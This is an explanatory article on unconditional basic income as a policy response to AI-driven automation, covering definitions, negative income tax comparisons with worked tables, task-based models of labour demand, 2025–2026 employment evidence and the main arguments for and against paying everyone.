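# Unconditional basic income as a response to unemployment caused by automation

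## What is an unconditional basic income?

An unconditional basic income is a regular cash payment to every person in a country or other community, whatever they earn and whether or not they work. Many writers call it a universal basic income, or UBI. Supporters have wanted it for many reasons, from ending poverty to simplifying the welfare system. Much of the recent interest comes from a fear that machines and software will take over a large share of paid work, leaving many people in need of an income that doesn't depend on a job.

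Most researchers start from the definition of the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association of scholars and campaigners. BIEN's *About basic income* lists five features. The payment is made at regular intervals, not as a one-off grant. It is paid in cash that people can spend as they like, not in food vouchers or free housing. It goes to individuals, whereas many welfare programmes pay households. Everyone receives it, and there is no means test or requirement to work or look for work.

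Torry (2024), in *Basic Income*, notes that the definition does not set an amount, say who "all" are, or give an interval between payments. The amount is the hardest part to settle. Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, count a payment as a basic income only if a person could live on it without other earnings, while BIEN would accept $10 a month. A common compromise is to call a payment that covers basic needs a full basic income and anything smaller a partial one, but it can still be unclear which kind a payment is. For example, $12,000 a year, a common figure in American proposals, nearly reached the 2017 US poverty line of $12,752 for an adult living alone, and prices have risen since.

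### Guaranteed income and negative income tax

Two other policies are often called basic income. A guaranteed income is also regular cash without conditions, but the Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* uses the term only for payments to a chosen group of residents, usually people on low incomes. Nearly all the US trials that newspapers describe as basic income are guaranteed income pilots. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 such pilots between 2017 and 2025, with more than 40,000 recipients. One of the largest, which Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, enrolled only people aged 21 to 40 with household incomes below three times the poverty line.

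A negative income tax pays the most to people with no earnings and reduces the payment at a set rate as they earn more. Above some level of earnings, the payment reaches zero and the person starts paying tax. Hoynes and Rothstein compare cash programmes by how much a person with no earnings gets, the level of earnings at which the money starts to be withdrawn, and how fast it is withdrawn. A pure basic income is never withdrawn, while a negative income tax is withdrawn from the first dollar earned. Traditional American cash welfare, which ended in 1996, let a family earn a little and then cut the benefit by at least 66 cents for each further dollar, and for most of its history by the full dollar.

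Universal basic capital is less closely related to a basic income. It gives everyone part ownership of firms or of a public fund, and people live partly on the profits.

### A worked example

A basic income can be no more generous than a negative income tax once the tax that pays for it is counted. It looks far more generous because it sends money to the rich as well as the poor.

Suppose the government pays every adult $12,000 a year and taxes all earnings at a flat 30%. A person who earns $20,000 pays $6,000 in tax, receives $12,000, and ends up with $26,000. If the government instead runs a negative income tax with a guarantee of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 30%, the same person loses 30 cents of the guarantee for each dollar earned. That leaves a payment of $6,000 and a final income of $26,000 again. The payment runs out at earnings of $40,000, and the second scheme taxes anything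 above that at 30%.

| Earnings | Basic income: payment received | Basic income: tax paid | Negative income tax: payment or tax | Final income under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | receives $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | receives $6,000 | $26,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | nothing either way | $40,000 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | pays $12,000 | $68,000 |

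In both cases final income is $12,000 plus 70% of earnings. A person breaks even when their earnings equal the payment divided by the tax rate, which is $12,000 / 0.3 = $40,000.

The government's accounts do look different, because across these four people the basic income pays out $48,000 and collects $42,000, while the negative income tax pays out $18,000 and collects $12,000. Both leave a $6,000 shortfall, because the four earn $35,000 on average and a 30% tax covers a $12,000 payment only when average earnings are at least $40,000. The headline cost of a basic income is therefore a poor guide to how much money it moves from one person to another.

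In *How to Increase Taxes on the Rich (If You Must)*, Mankiw (2019) presented a similar pair of plans to a group of undergraduates, with a 20% rate and a break-even point of $60,000. Over 90% preferred the plan that withdrew the money from higher earners. They thought it absurd to send cheques to billionaires, but overlooked that the billionaires would pay much more in tax than they received.

The equivalence holds only if the two schedules match at every level of earnings, and a real negative income tax might not have a single flat rate. *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari* compares the two policies in a simulation fitted to American incomes and wealth. The best basic income in the model pays everyone 7.2% of average income. A negative income tax that is generous to the very poor and then shrinks quickly does about as well for average welfare on a budget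 of only 2.3% of GDP. Part of that gap is probably due to the bookkeeping effect in the table, but it also matters that poor people in the second scheme lose their benefit quickly as they start to earn.

A basic income can arrive every month without anyone checking what a person earned, while a negative income tax needs a record of earnings, which may come late or contain mistakes. Milton Friedman, who popularized the negative income tax, described it in terms of families, whereas BIEN defines a basic income as a payment to individuals.

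### Why people might work less

The same numbers show two ways a basic income could change how much people work. The income effect is the change in work caused by having more money when the reward for an extra hour stays the same. For example, someone with $12,000 already in the bank may turn down a night shift. The substitution effect is the change in work caused by a change in that reward.

Compared with a world that has no taxes or benefits, the scheme's 30% tax cuts the take-home pay of a person who can earn $20 an hour to $14. If that person works 2,000 hours a year and earns $40,000, the $12,000 payment and the tax cancel out. There is essentially no income effect, but an hour off now costs $14 instead of $20, and this substitution effect encourages the person to work less. For a person with no job, both effects discourage work, because the $12,000 arrives regardless and the first hour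 of work pays less than it did. For a person earning $80,000, the effects conflict. That person is $12,000 poorer, which is a reason to work more, but also keeps less of each hour's pay, which is a reason to work less.

The effect of a basic income on the reward for working depends on how the new taxes and benefits compare with the existing ones, and some people would be better rewarded. A parent who loses 66 cents of welfare for each dollar earned would keep far more of each dollar under a 30% tax rate, provided the basic income replaced the old benefit.

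Hoynes and Rothstein use earlier research on labour supply to estimate roughly how much a basic income would reduce work. A payment of $12,000 per adult would raise the mean income of single-adult families by about a third. Studies suggest that a 1% rise in income reduces hours by about 0.05% to 0.1%, so the payment alone would reduce hours by 1.6% to 3.3%. If the payment were withdrawn as family income rose from the median to the 75th percentile, they estimate that the substitution effect would reduce total work by about 3%. These estimates are small, but they depend on the assumption that people respond to a large permanent payment in proportion to how they respond to small ones. The evidence for that is thin and comes mostly from lottery winners.

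Cash trials measure only the first of the two effects. In Vivalt and colleagues' trial, two charities gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Because no one's tax rate rose to fund the payments, the trial isolated the income effect, as the researchers intended. It did not measure how people would react to a 30% tax on their wages, or what people who pay more than they receive would do. The negative income tax experiments that the US government funded between 1968 and 1982 varied the withdrawal rate, so they provide evidence on both effects.

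### From Thomas Paine to the robots

The idea is much older than the worry about automation. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American Revolution, argued that the earth was common property and that landowners owed everyone else rent for it. He proposed an inheritance tax to fund a grant to each young adult and a pension for the old. Most adults would have received nothing in most years, so this was not a basic income. Thomas Spence, an English radical, responded the same year with a proposal closer to one, in which every member of the community would receive a regular share of land rents.

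In the early 1940s, while Britain was planning its postwar welfare state, the writer and politician Juliet Rhys-Williams proposed replacing much of it with a payment to individuals, and developed the first model of a negative income tax. Milton Friedman brought that idea to a wide American audience in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). In one of his later examples, a family with no income received $1,500, which was half the gap between its income and a break-even level of $3,000. Friedman wanted the scheme to replace existing welfare programmes. People on the left also supported it, often as an addition to those programmes, and in 1968 more than 1,000 economists signed a letter in favour of a guaranteed income.

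President Richard Nixon proposed a version in 1969, the Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed a minimum income to families with children. Friedman first backed it and then testified against it, because it would have run alongside the old programmes. Congress never enacted the plan. In 1975 it created the earned income tax credit instead, which tops up low wages and pays nothing to people who don't work. American policy continued in that direction for decades.

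Kearney and Mogstad (2019), in *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges*, describe basic income as an idea that resurfaces from time to time. Its latest return was abrupt. Hoynes and Rothstein found that the phrase "universal basic income" never appeared in the *New York Times* before 2014 but appeared 30 times in 2017. In June 2016 Switzerland held the first national referendum on the idea, and 23.1% voted yes, according to Prochazka's (2026) essay for BIEN, *How basic income became impossible to ignore*. Andrew Yang then ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a promise of $1,000 a month for every American adult, with automation as his main argument for it. According to Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, anxiety about automation is one of the main reasons for the idea's popularity.

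No country has a full basic income. The closest thing to a national scheme is in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state of about 40,000 people. RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* reports that 33,000 citizens registered for the first quarterly payment of $200 in November 2025, whatever their age, job or income. The scheme meets all five of BIEN's conditions, but it is only a partial basic income because it pays $800 a year, about an eighth of the country's 2023 GDP per person of $6,417. It may not last, as the directors of the IMF (2025) have urged the government to replace it with support for the most vulnerable.

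The scheme is also a weak precedent for a country facing automation. Its main purpose is to slow emigration. *Beyond Cash*, an article by Nematova and Ryu for the UN Development Programme, reports that the population fell from 53,158 in 2011 to 42,418 in 2021. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that most of the money comes from an agreement with the United States. Because the scheme isn't funded by a large new tax on Marshallese wages, it resembles a cash trial more than the example above. Alaska's yearly dividend, which is funded by oil revenue, has the same limitation.

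In the worked example, a basic income replaces only part of the wage a worker loses to automation. A worker earning $80,000 has $68,000 after the tax and the payment, and $12,000 after losing the job. A worker earning $20,000 falls from $26,000 to the same $12,000. In the economic model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a basic income raises the minimum standard of living, but firms automate exactly as much as they would have without it.

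A second question is whether the payments would make the economy grow faster. Output in rich countries has grown more slowly since the 1970s, and some economists think this slowdown has weakened employers' demand for workers more than machines have. If they are right, replacing wages would leave the underlying problem in place unless the payments also sped up growth.

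## How could automation reduce the demand for workers, and is it doing so?

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks. For example, an accountant records payments, checks them and explains the results to clients, and a new program might take over only the recording. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the standard model of automation on this idea in papers from 2018 and 2019. In their model, a new machine can both eliminate some work and raise the demand for workers, and total labour demand rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

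### The task model

Automation directly reduces the demand for workers by displacing them. When a machine does a task more cheaply than a person, firms switch to the machine, and money that used to pay wages goes to the machine's owner. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them, which raises output per worker and eliminates three jobs.

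The kiosks also save the shop money. If it lowers its prices, customers have more to spend, and if it doesn't, its owners do. Some of that spending pays for work that people still do, in the same shop or elsewhere. Economists call this the productivity effect. It is small when the machine is only slightly better than the person. A kiosk that costs almost as much as the cashiers saves almost nothing, but it displaces as many of them as a cheaper kiosk would. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies. *The AI Layoff Trap* argues that firms may adopt too many of them, because each firm bears only part of the lost sales when displaced workers spend less.

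The productivity effect also depends on how much more people buy when a price falls. Wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply after the mechanized loom spread, and farm employment collapsed because demand for food grew more slowly than farm productivity. The economist David Autor thinks health care, education and software are different, because demand for them looks almost limitless.

Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points when the AI costs 70% of a human wage, and by 9.2 points when it costs the same as a human. This is only a simulation, but it illustrates how cheaper AI can do less harm to workers because it lets firms expand.

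The last part of the model is reinstatement, the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by Autor and colleagues that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Without reinstatement, each round of automation would leave people with a smaller share of the economy's work.

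### When total labour demand rises and when it falls

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and buyers always spend the same amount on each. People do 60 of them and machines do 40, so if output is 100, total wages are 60. Then machines take over 10 of the human tasks.

If the machines do those tasks at half the cost, output rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7%, because a tenth of all tasks become half as expensive. People now do 50 of the 100 tasks, so they earn half of the output of 107, or about 54. If the machines do the tasks at a tenth of the cost, output rises by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 26%, and total wages go up. The last row of the table is for the mediocre machine again, but with new human tasks that replace old machine tasks.

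| Case | Tasks people do, out of 100 | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Machines take 10 tasks at half the cost | 50 | 107 | 54 |
| Machines take 10 tasks at a tenth of the cost | 50 | 126 | 63 |
| Machines take 10 tasks at half the cost, and 8 new human tasks appear | 58 | 107 | 62 |

Without any new tasks, output would have to grow by 20% to keep total wages at 60, since 60/50 = 1.2. For that to happen, machines would have to cost about one-sixth as much as the people they replace. With enough new tasks, even a mediocre machine leaves workers better off.

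In the second row, everyone could keep a job if average pay fell by about 11%. If pay can't fall that far, for example because of a minimum wage, employers will cut jobs instead. The example also leaves out investment. If firms use their savings to build more equipment, output grows further and wages end up higher than the table shows.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the displacement of workers from automated tasks and their reinstatement in new tasks roughly balanced in the United States until 1987, and that reinstatement has been weaker since (cited in Wossnig, 2026, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*). Weaker reinstatement, rather than slow growth, could therefore explain weak labour demand.

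### Four outcomes that call for different policies

In the task model, "AI taking the jobs" could mean at least four different things, and a basic income suits some of them much better than others.

The mildest way automation could reduce demand for workers is a temporary shock, in which jobs disappear before new ones replace them. Esposito and Zhang looked for this pattern in US data from the computing era. In the industries most exposed to automation, established firms had already fallen behind by 1982. New firms in those industries seem to have made up much of the gap by 1998, but the later estimates are too noisy to be sure. In their model, a sudden gain in AI efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once, while the same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only about a quarter of a percent, and the dip closes after about seven years. Workers in this situation need money and perhaps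 retraining for a few years, which seems a weak reason to pay everyone permanently. A recession could make the shock more abrupt. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 90% of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of recessions.

Automation could also lower wages without putting anyone out of work, as in the second row of the table. The unemployment rate wouldn't rise, and unemployment insurance wouldn't cover the lost pay. A top-up to low earnings, a basic income or a negative income tax would reach these workers.

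Firms could also keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. Total employment would hardly change for some years, and nearly all the harm would fall on young people. They would lose pay and the practice that turns a junior analyst into a senior one. Cash can make up for the lost pay, but young people would need help with hiring and training to get that practice.

The fourth outcome, a permanent fall in labour demand, is the one most advocates of basic income as a response to automation have in mind. It requires reinstatement to fail, which could happen if machines can do the new tasks as well as the old ones. If people did only one of the 100 tasks in the example, output would have to be 60 times as large for total wages to stay the same.

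In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model what happens to wages as AI approaches AGI, which they define as AI that can do every task a person can do. Their model ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines can do increasingly complex ones. If there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, and enough of the work is very complex, some tasks always remain for people and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall well before then if automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. So even if AI keeps improving, the result for workers depends on how much very complex work there is, which nobody has measured.

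Cheng and Schaal think the mild and severe outcomes are stages of one transition, with familiar job losses in particular occupations first and a restructuring of the whole economy later. If they are right, the best policy will change over time, and evidence about the first stage is of little use for predicting when the second will begin.

### Unemployment and layoffs in late 2026

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards and clearly not mass unemployment. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year. The official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it misses displaced workers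 who have stopped looking.

Retirement and lower immigration also shrink a labour force, and Carl Weinberg, the chief economist at High Frequency Economics, thinks the United States is running out of people to hire. A shortage of workers should make wages rise quickly, but hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%. These figures fit falling wages better than a shortage of workers, though one year is weak evidence that wages are falling.

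The most quoted numbers on AI and jobs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts US employers announce. According to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's figures, employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, 28% of the month's total, and for 142,393 from January to November, 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

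These counts are weak evidence, for several reasons:

- They record the reasons employers give. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that nobody independently checks what drove each cut, and a company may prefer to tell investors about AI than about poor sales.
- They include plans that may take years. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, mentions Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.
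- A few large announcements can swing them. November's AI figure was more than 16 times October's, and AI can't have become 16 times better at replacing people in a month.
- They leave out the people whom firms never hire, who may be the larger group.

Total announced cuts also fell to 692,510 in the first 11 months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. A wave of AI layoffs on top of the usual ones should have raised the total. But the decline doesn't prove that AI is harmless, because government cuts were unusually high in 2025 and fell by 92%.

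*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey from the summer of 2026 in which about 3% of 1,250 American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI. Three percent of all US workers would be close to 5 million people, more than 20 times the 214,218 cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023. But 3% of the sample is only about 38 people, who may be wrong about why they lost their jobs. Neither the survey nor the employers' count can establish how many people AI has displaced.

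### Entry-level hiring

The best evidence of an effect concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mainly does the work instead of assisting a person, as would be expected if AI were displacing workers. Firms adjusted the number of jobs but hardly changed pay.

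Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found a similar pattern in unemployment, which has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations lose their jobs no faster than before but take longer to find new ones. A report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), estimates that there are 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings open to beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in other industries.

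A gap between a trend line and the actual figures doesn't show what caused it, and according to the report, high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Technology and finance firms hired many people in 2021 and also use AI heavily. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to address this problem by comparing workers within the same firm and excluding technology companies, and their result held.

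Other researchers find that AI has had little or no effect on employment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied the summer of 2026 because they thought it might be the first in which firms used enough AI for an effect to show. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees, even when the researchers counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

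These results may be compatible. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as a loss in the payroll study but as employed in the unemployment figures. If this is common, AI is already keeping some young people out of good careers without leaving them unemployed.

In *Aggregate or Structural?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) try to estimate how much AI has contributed to the slower rate at which unemployed Americans have left unemployment since mid-2023. The slowdown is sharpest among people with steady work histories in occupations exposed to AI, but this group is small and accounts for at most a third of the overall decline. Workers in less exposed occupations account for about half. The study measures exposure with an index from 2020, before ChatGPT, so it may have misclassified some occupations. Still,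 something other than AI is probably causing most of the slowdown.

Esposito and Zhang found no relationship between an industry's exposure to language models and its job creation or destruction up to the first quarter of 2026. They note that their model predicts this result if firms adopt AI gradually, but that one would also see it if AI had no effect on jobs. Business registrations should show new activity earlier than payrolls do, and studies of them find 10% to 20% more new firms in industries where AI can help founders with their work. It is too early to say how many people those firms will employ.

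Official forecasts are modest. Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and create a similar number, according to *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026). The lost jobs would be less than 2% of German jobs, although the people who lose them may not be able to do the new ones.

### Who expects what

Tawil sorts opinion into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and doubts that new jobs will make up for all the losses. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, and Senator Bernie Sanders have given similar warnings. The patient expect the same kind of change over several decades. They include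 Acemoglu and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology". The excited expect AI to create more work than it destroys. The investor Marc Andreessen is sure of this, while Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson think it is possible if firms and governments make good choices. Brynjolfsson is also the lead author of the payroll study above, so a person can believe both that AI is hurting young workers now and that it could help workers overall.

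One disagreement is about how quickly automation will reduce the demand for workers. In spring 2026, people who expected slow change could point to the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that take people days. In March, the best system matched a human professional on only 4.17% of them. By November, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its latest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That increase seriously weakens the argument that AI can't do complex work. It doesn't answer their other argument, that firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, as factories took more than forty years to make the most of electricity.

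The other disagreement is about how far new tasks will make up for automated ones. In Wossnig's 2026 simulation of an automating economy, the labour share settles at about 60% when new tasks balance the automated ones and at about 40% when there are no new tasks. Wossnig then assumes that some fraction of the displaced labour becomes unemployment and the rest shows up as lower pay. If that fraction is high and there are no new tasks, unemployment heads towards half the workforce. If the fraction is moderate and new tasks balance the automated ones, unemployment settles between 10% and 20% after a larger spike during the transition. Output is the same in every case, so a powerful technology could lead to either outcome.

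The simulation can't show which case is realistic because the fraction is an assumption. Moving it from 10% to 50% changes the unemployment rate by more than 20 percentage points. The fraction also determines whether the losses take the form of unemployment or low pay. It is therefore the most important figure for choosing a policy, but it has the least evidence behind it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* presents another model, fitted to US data, in which the economy can end up in three different states under the same assumptions. In one, nobody uses AI. In another, productivity more than triples and employment falls by 23% in the long run, with half of that loss in the first five years. In the third, AI drives endless growth and has little effect on employment.

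## Why pay everyone when machines take over work?

Supporters give at least five reasons for responding to automation with a basic income. Some apply only if demand for labour falls permanently, while others would apply even if AI never put anyone out of work.

### If wages stop reaching most people

Most households live on wages, or on pensions that earlier wages paid for. If AI permanently took over most paid work, the economy might produce more than ever, but the income would go to the owners of the machines, and a minority of households own most capital. Everyone else would need another source of income, and a regular payment from the government is an obvious one.

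This reasoning applies only to a widespread and permanent loss of work. Wages return after a temporary shock, and most people keep theirs when the loss is partial. The reasoning also assumes that the government can tax what the machines produce, which won't happen by default. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework for AI's impact on work, points out that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital. As income moved from wages to profits, the government would collect a smaller share of the economy while more people needed support.

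Even if Congress fixed the tax system, people would depend on whoever controls the payment. Workers can strike or change employers, but people who live on a government payment can do neither, and the government can cut the payment or attach conditions to it. Alaska's dividend goes to nearly every resident and is popular, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it in 2016, after oil prices fell.

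Supporters reply that people without wages always depend on someone. Without a basic income, they may depend on a relative, a charity, or a caseworker who can stop a benefit over a missed appointment. Officials have no such power over a universal payment, and a government that cuts it has to cut it for every voter at once. This is a good answer to the worry about petty officials, but a weaker one to the worry about a national government, or about a few firms that pay most of the taxes and want to pay less. Part ownership of those firms might be harder to take away than cash.

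### Insurance against an unknown loss

*Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an interview in which Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that nobody knows how many people will lose their jobs to AI or how long they will be out of work. Unemployment insurance handles this uncertainty badly because it depends on a record of previous employment. It offers little to people who have been out of work for a long time, and nothing to a graduate who never got a first job. If AI has mostly hurt workers aged 22 to 25, as payroll evidence suggests, the existing insurance is weakest for the people who need it most. An unconditional payment would cover all of these people.

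The best time to agree on a scheme may be before it is needed. People will pay for fire insurance before they know whose house will burn, but the owners of undamaged houses have no reason to start paying afterwards. Marinescu worries that the winners from AI will eventually ask why they should pay for other people's problems, and says that "right now, we don't yet know exactly who wins, who loses". Mureithi reports that Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, a German basic income organisation, also wants people to have a secure income before a crisis in the labour market.

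Ryan Bourne, an economist at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks a basic income is premature. In *Debatable*, Bourne (2026) accepts that AI is displacing some tasks and reducing entry-level hiring in some industries, but calls mass unemployment speculative. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, about half the federal budget, to solve a problem that hasn't appeared. German evidence supports his view for now, as ntv's *IAB-Studie* (2026) reports that the Institute for Employment Research in Nuremberg found no significant job losses from AI in Germany so far.

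Bourne also has a theoretical reason for doubt, comparative advantage. Even if AI became better than people at everything, there would be a limited amount of it, so it would make sense to use it where its advantage over people was greatest and leave the rest to them. This is correct, but it only guarantees that people will have something to do, not that they will earn a wage they can live on. If software can do an hour of bookkeeping for 50 cents, nobody will pay a person $20 for that hour. In Korinek and Suh's model, people can all keep working while their wages collapse.

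A government could pass the law and the taxes for a basic income now, and start the payments only when the labour market deteriorates past some threshold. Choosing the threshold is difficult. Anthropic would use the unemployment rate as the main trigger for stronger measures, because people understand it and statisticians measure it regularly. But in November 2026 the US rate was low partly because people had left the labour force, so a trigger based on that rate alone could fail when workers stop looking for jobs. Anthropic therefore suggests also watching participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share.

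Bourne's objection is about when to insure. Another objection is that a basic income is crude insurance, since it pays the same to people who have lost nothing as to people who have lost everything. Someone who has lost a well-paid job and still has a mortgage wants a benefit linked to the old wage. For a temporary shock, extending unemployment insurance to new entrants to the workforce and making it last longer would be better than paying everyone the same amount.

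If people stay out of work for years, Anthropic thinks benefits should converge on a common floor, because it is hard to justify paying people indefinitely in proportion to what they used to earn. It sees such a floor as a step towards mechanisms like a basic income. The insurance argument therefore supports deciding early in every case, but supports a flat payment mainly if the loss of work lasts.

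### Nobody has to prove that a machine took the job

The United States has tried paying people according to why they lost their jobs. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, groups of workers petition the Department of Labor, and its investigators decide whether foreign trade contributed to the layoffs. The programme stopped accepting new groups in 2022.

Job losses caused by AI would be much harder to trace than those caused by imports. A firm might lay off ten people because sales fell, then discover that software lets it manage without them. Another firm might not replace people who leave, and the graduates it would otherwise have hired couldn't file a claim because they wouldn't know they had missed out on a job there. Employers would also learn to give whichever reason suited them. A basic income avoids these problems because eligibility doesn't depend on why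 someone is out of work.

However, this argument only rules out benefits that depend on the cause of a job loss. To get ordinary unemployment benefits, people have to show that they have no job, not that a machine was responsible. Anthropic's proposal for a recession with about 10% unemployment is similar, and would make monthly payments to people who have used up their unemployment insurance and to new workers who have searched for a job for some time without success. Why not do that instead of sending money to people who don't need it?

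Suppose an economy has 100 adults, of whom 10 have lost their jobs and 90 earn $60,000 each. The government can pay $12,000 each to all 100 adults or only to the 10 without jobs, and either way it funds the payments with a flat tax on earnings.

| | Everyone receives $12,000 | Only people without a job receive $12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total payments | $1,200,000 | $120,000 |
| Tax rate needed | 22.2% | 2.2% |
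| Final income with no job | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Final income of a person earning $60,000 | $58,667 | $58,667 |
| Gain from taking a $20,000 job | $15,556 | $7,556 |
| Amount kept from an extra $100 of pay | $78 | $98 |

As in the earlier comparison with a negative income tax, each person's final income is the same under either scheme, so the objection that the money goes to people who don't need it is weak. The drawback of paying everyone is the higher tax rate, which gives 90 workers less reason to earn an extra $100. The benefit is that people without a job gain about twice as much from taking a poorly paid one, because they keep the payment when they start.

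The choice between a universal and a targeted payment depends on how many people have lost work. If 10 out of 100 adults have lost their jobs, the case for a targeted payment is strong, because a universal one raises the tax rate on the 90 who work to improve the incentives of the 10 who don't. If half the adults had no job, the universal scheme would need a 40% tax on the remaining wages and the targeted one 20%. Either tax would be hard to collect from wages alone, so proposals that assume very large job losses usually rely on taxing profits or capital gains.

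The targeted scheme in the table also misses people who still have a job but whose pay has fallen. This is a reason to base support on income, as a negative income tax does, rather than to pay everyone.

The strongest practical argument for paying everyone is speed. Anthropic notes that many American states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that were overwhelmed in the pandemic, and that these states took months to introduce emergency benefits and made billions of dollars of improper payments. A payment with no eligibility test can go wrong in far fewer ways, but it still needs a reliable list of people and bank accounts. In Anthropic's summary, broad payments are simple but imprecise, while payments tied to displacement are better targeted but harder to run.

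### The power to refuse a bad job

A person with no savings has to take the first job on offer, even if the shifts are unpredictable and the boss is abusive. A basic income of $1,000 a month would let that person wait for a better one. If enough people could wait, employers would have to improve bad jobs or pay more for them. Unemployment benefits give workers much less of this power, because a person who turns down a suitable job usually loses them. Supporters expect that unpleasant work would have to pay more, while people could afford to accept less for work they enjoy.

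The argument that a basic income gives workers bargaining power depends on employers needing people and on the payment being large enough to live on for a while, which the Marshall Islands' $200 a quarter isn't. A cleaner can bargain by refusing a badly paid job if the employer's only alternative is to hire another cleaner. But if a cleaning robot costs only slightly more than the old wage, the employer may buy it instead. A basic income could therefore encourage automation in jobs where machines are only just competitive, which is where automation benefits workers least.

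A basic income lets workers turn down jobs, which helps them if the loss of work is temporary or partial. After a temporary shock, an experienced analyst could spend six months looking for another analyst job instead of taking one in a warehouse. If the loss is partial, displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and push down pay. A basic income would let some of them stay out of work, which would limit the fall in wages. If demand for labour disappears permanently, being able to refuse work has no value because there are no job offers.

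### A share of a common inheritance

The people who build AI rely on writing, mathematics and electricity, which they didn't invent, and language models learn from text that millions of people wrote, mostly without payment. One argument for paying everyone is that the profits from AI are therefore partly a return on something that belongs to everyone. Mureithi, writing for BIEN, thinks basic income should both compensate people who lose their jobs and give everyone a share of the wealth that AI creates.

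The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, one of BIEN's founders, worked out a careful version of this idea in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He distinguishes formal freedom, the right to do something, from real freedom, which also requires the means to do it. He argues that a just society protects everyone's rights and then gives as much real freedom as possible to the people who have least. In his view, unconditional cash serves this goal better than a job or a voucher because people can use it for whatever life they want to lead.

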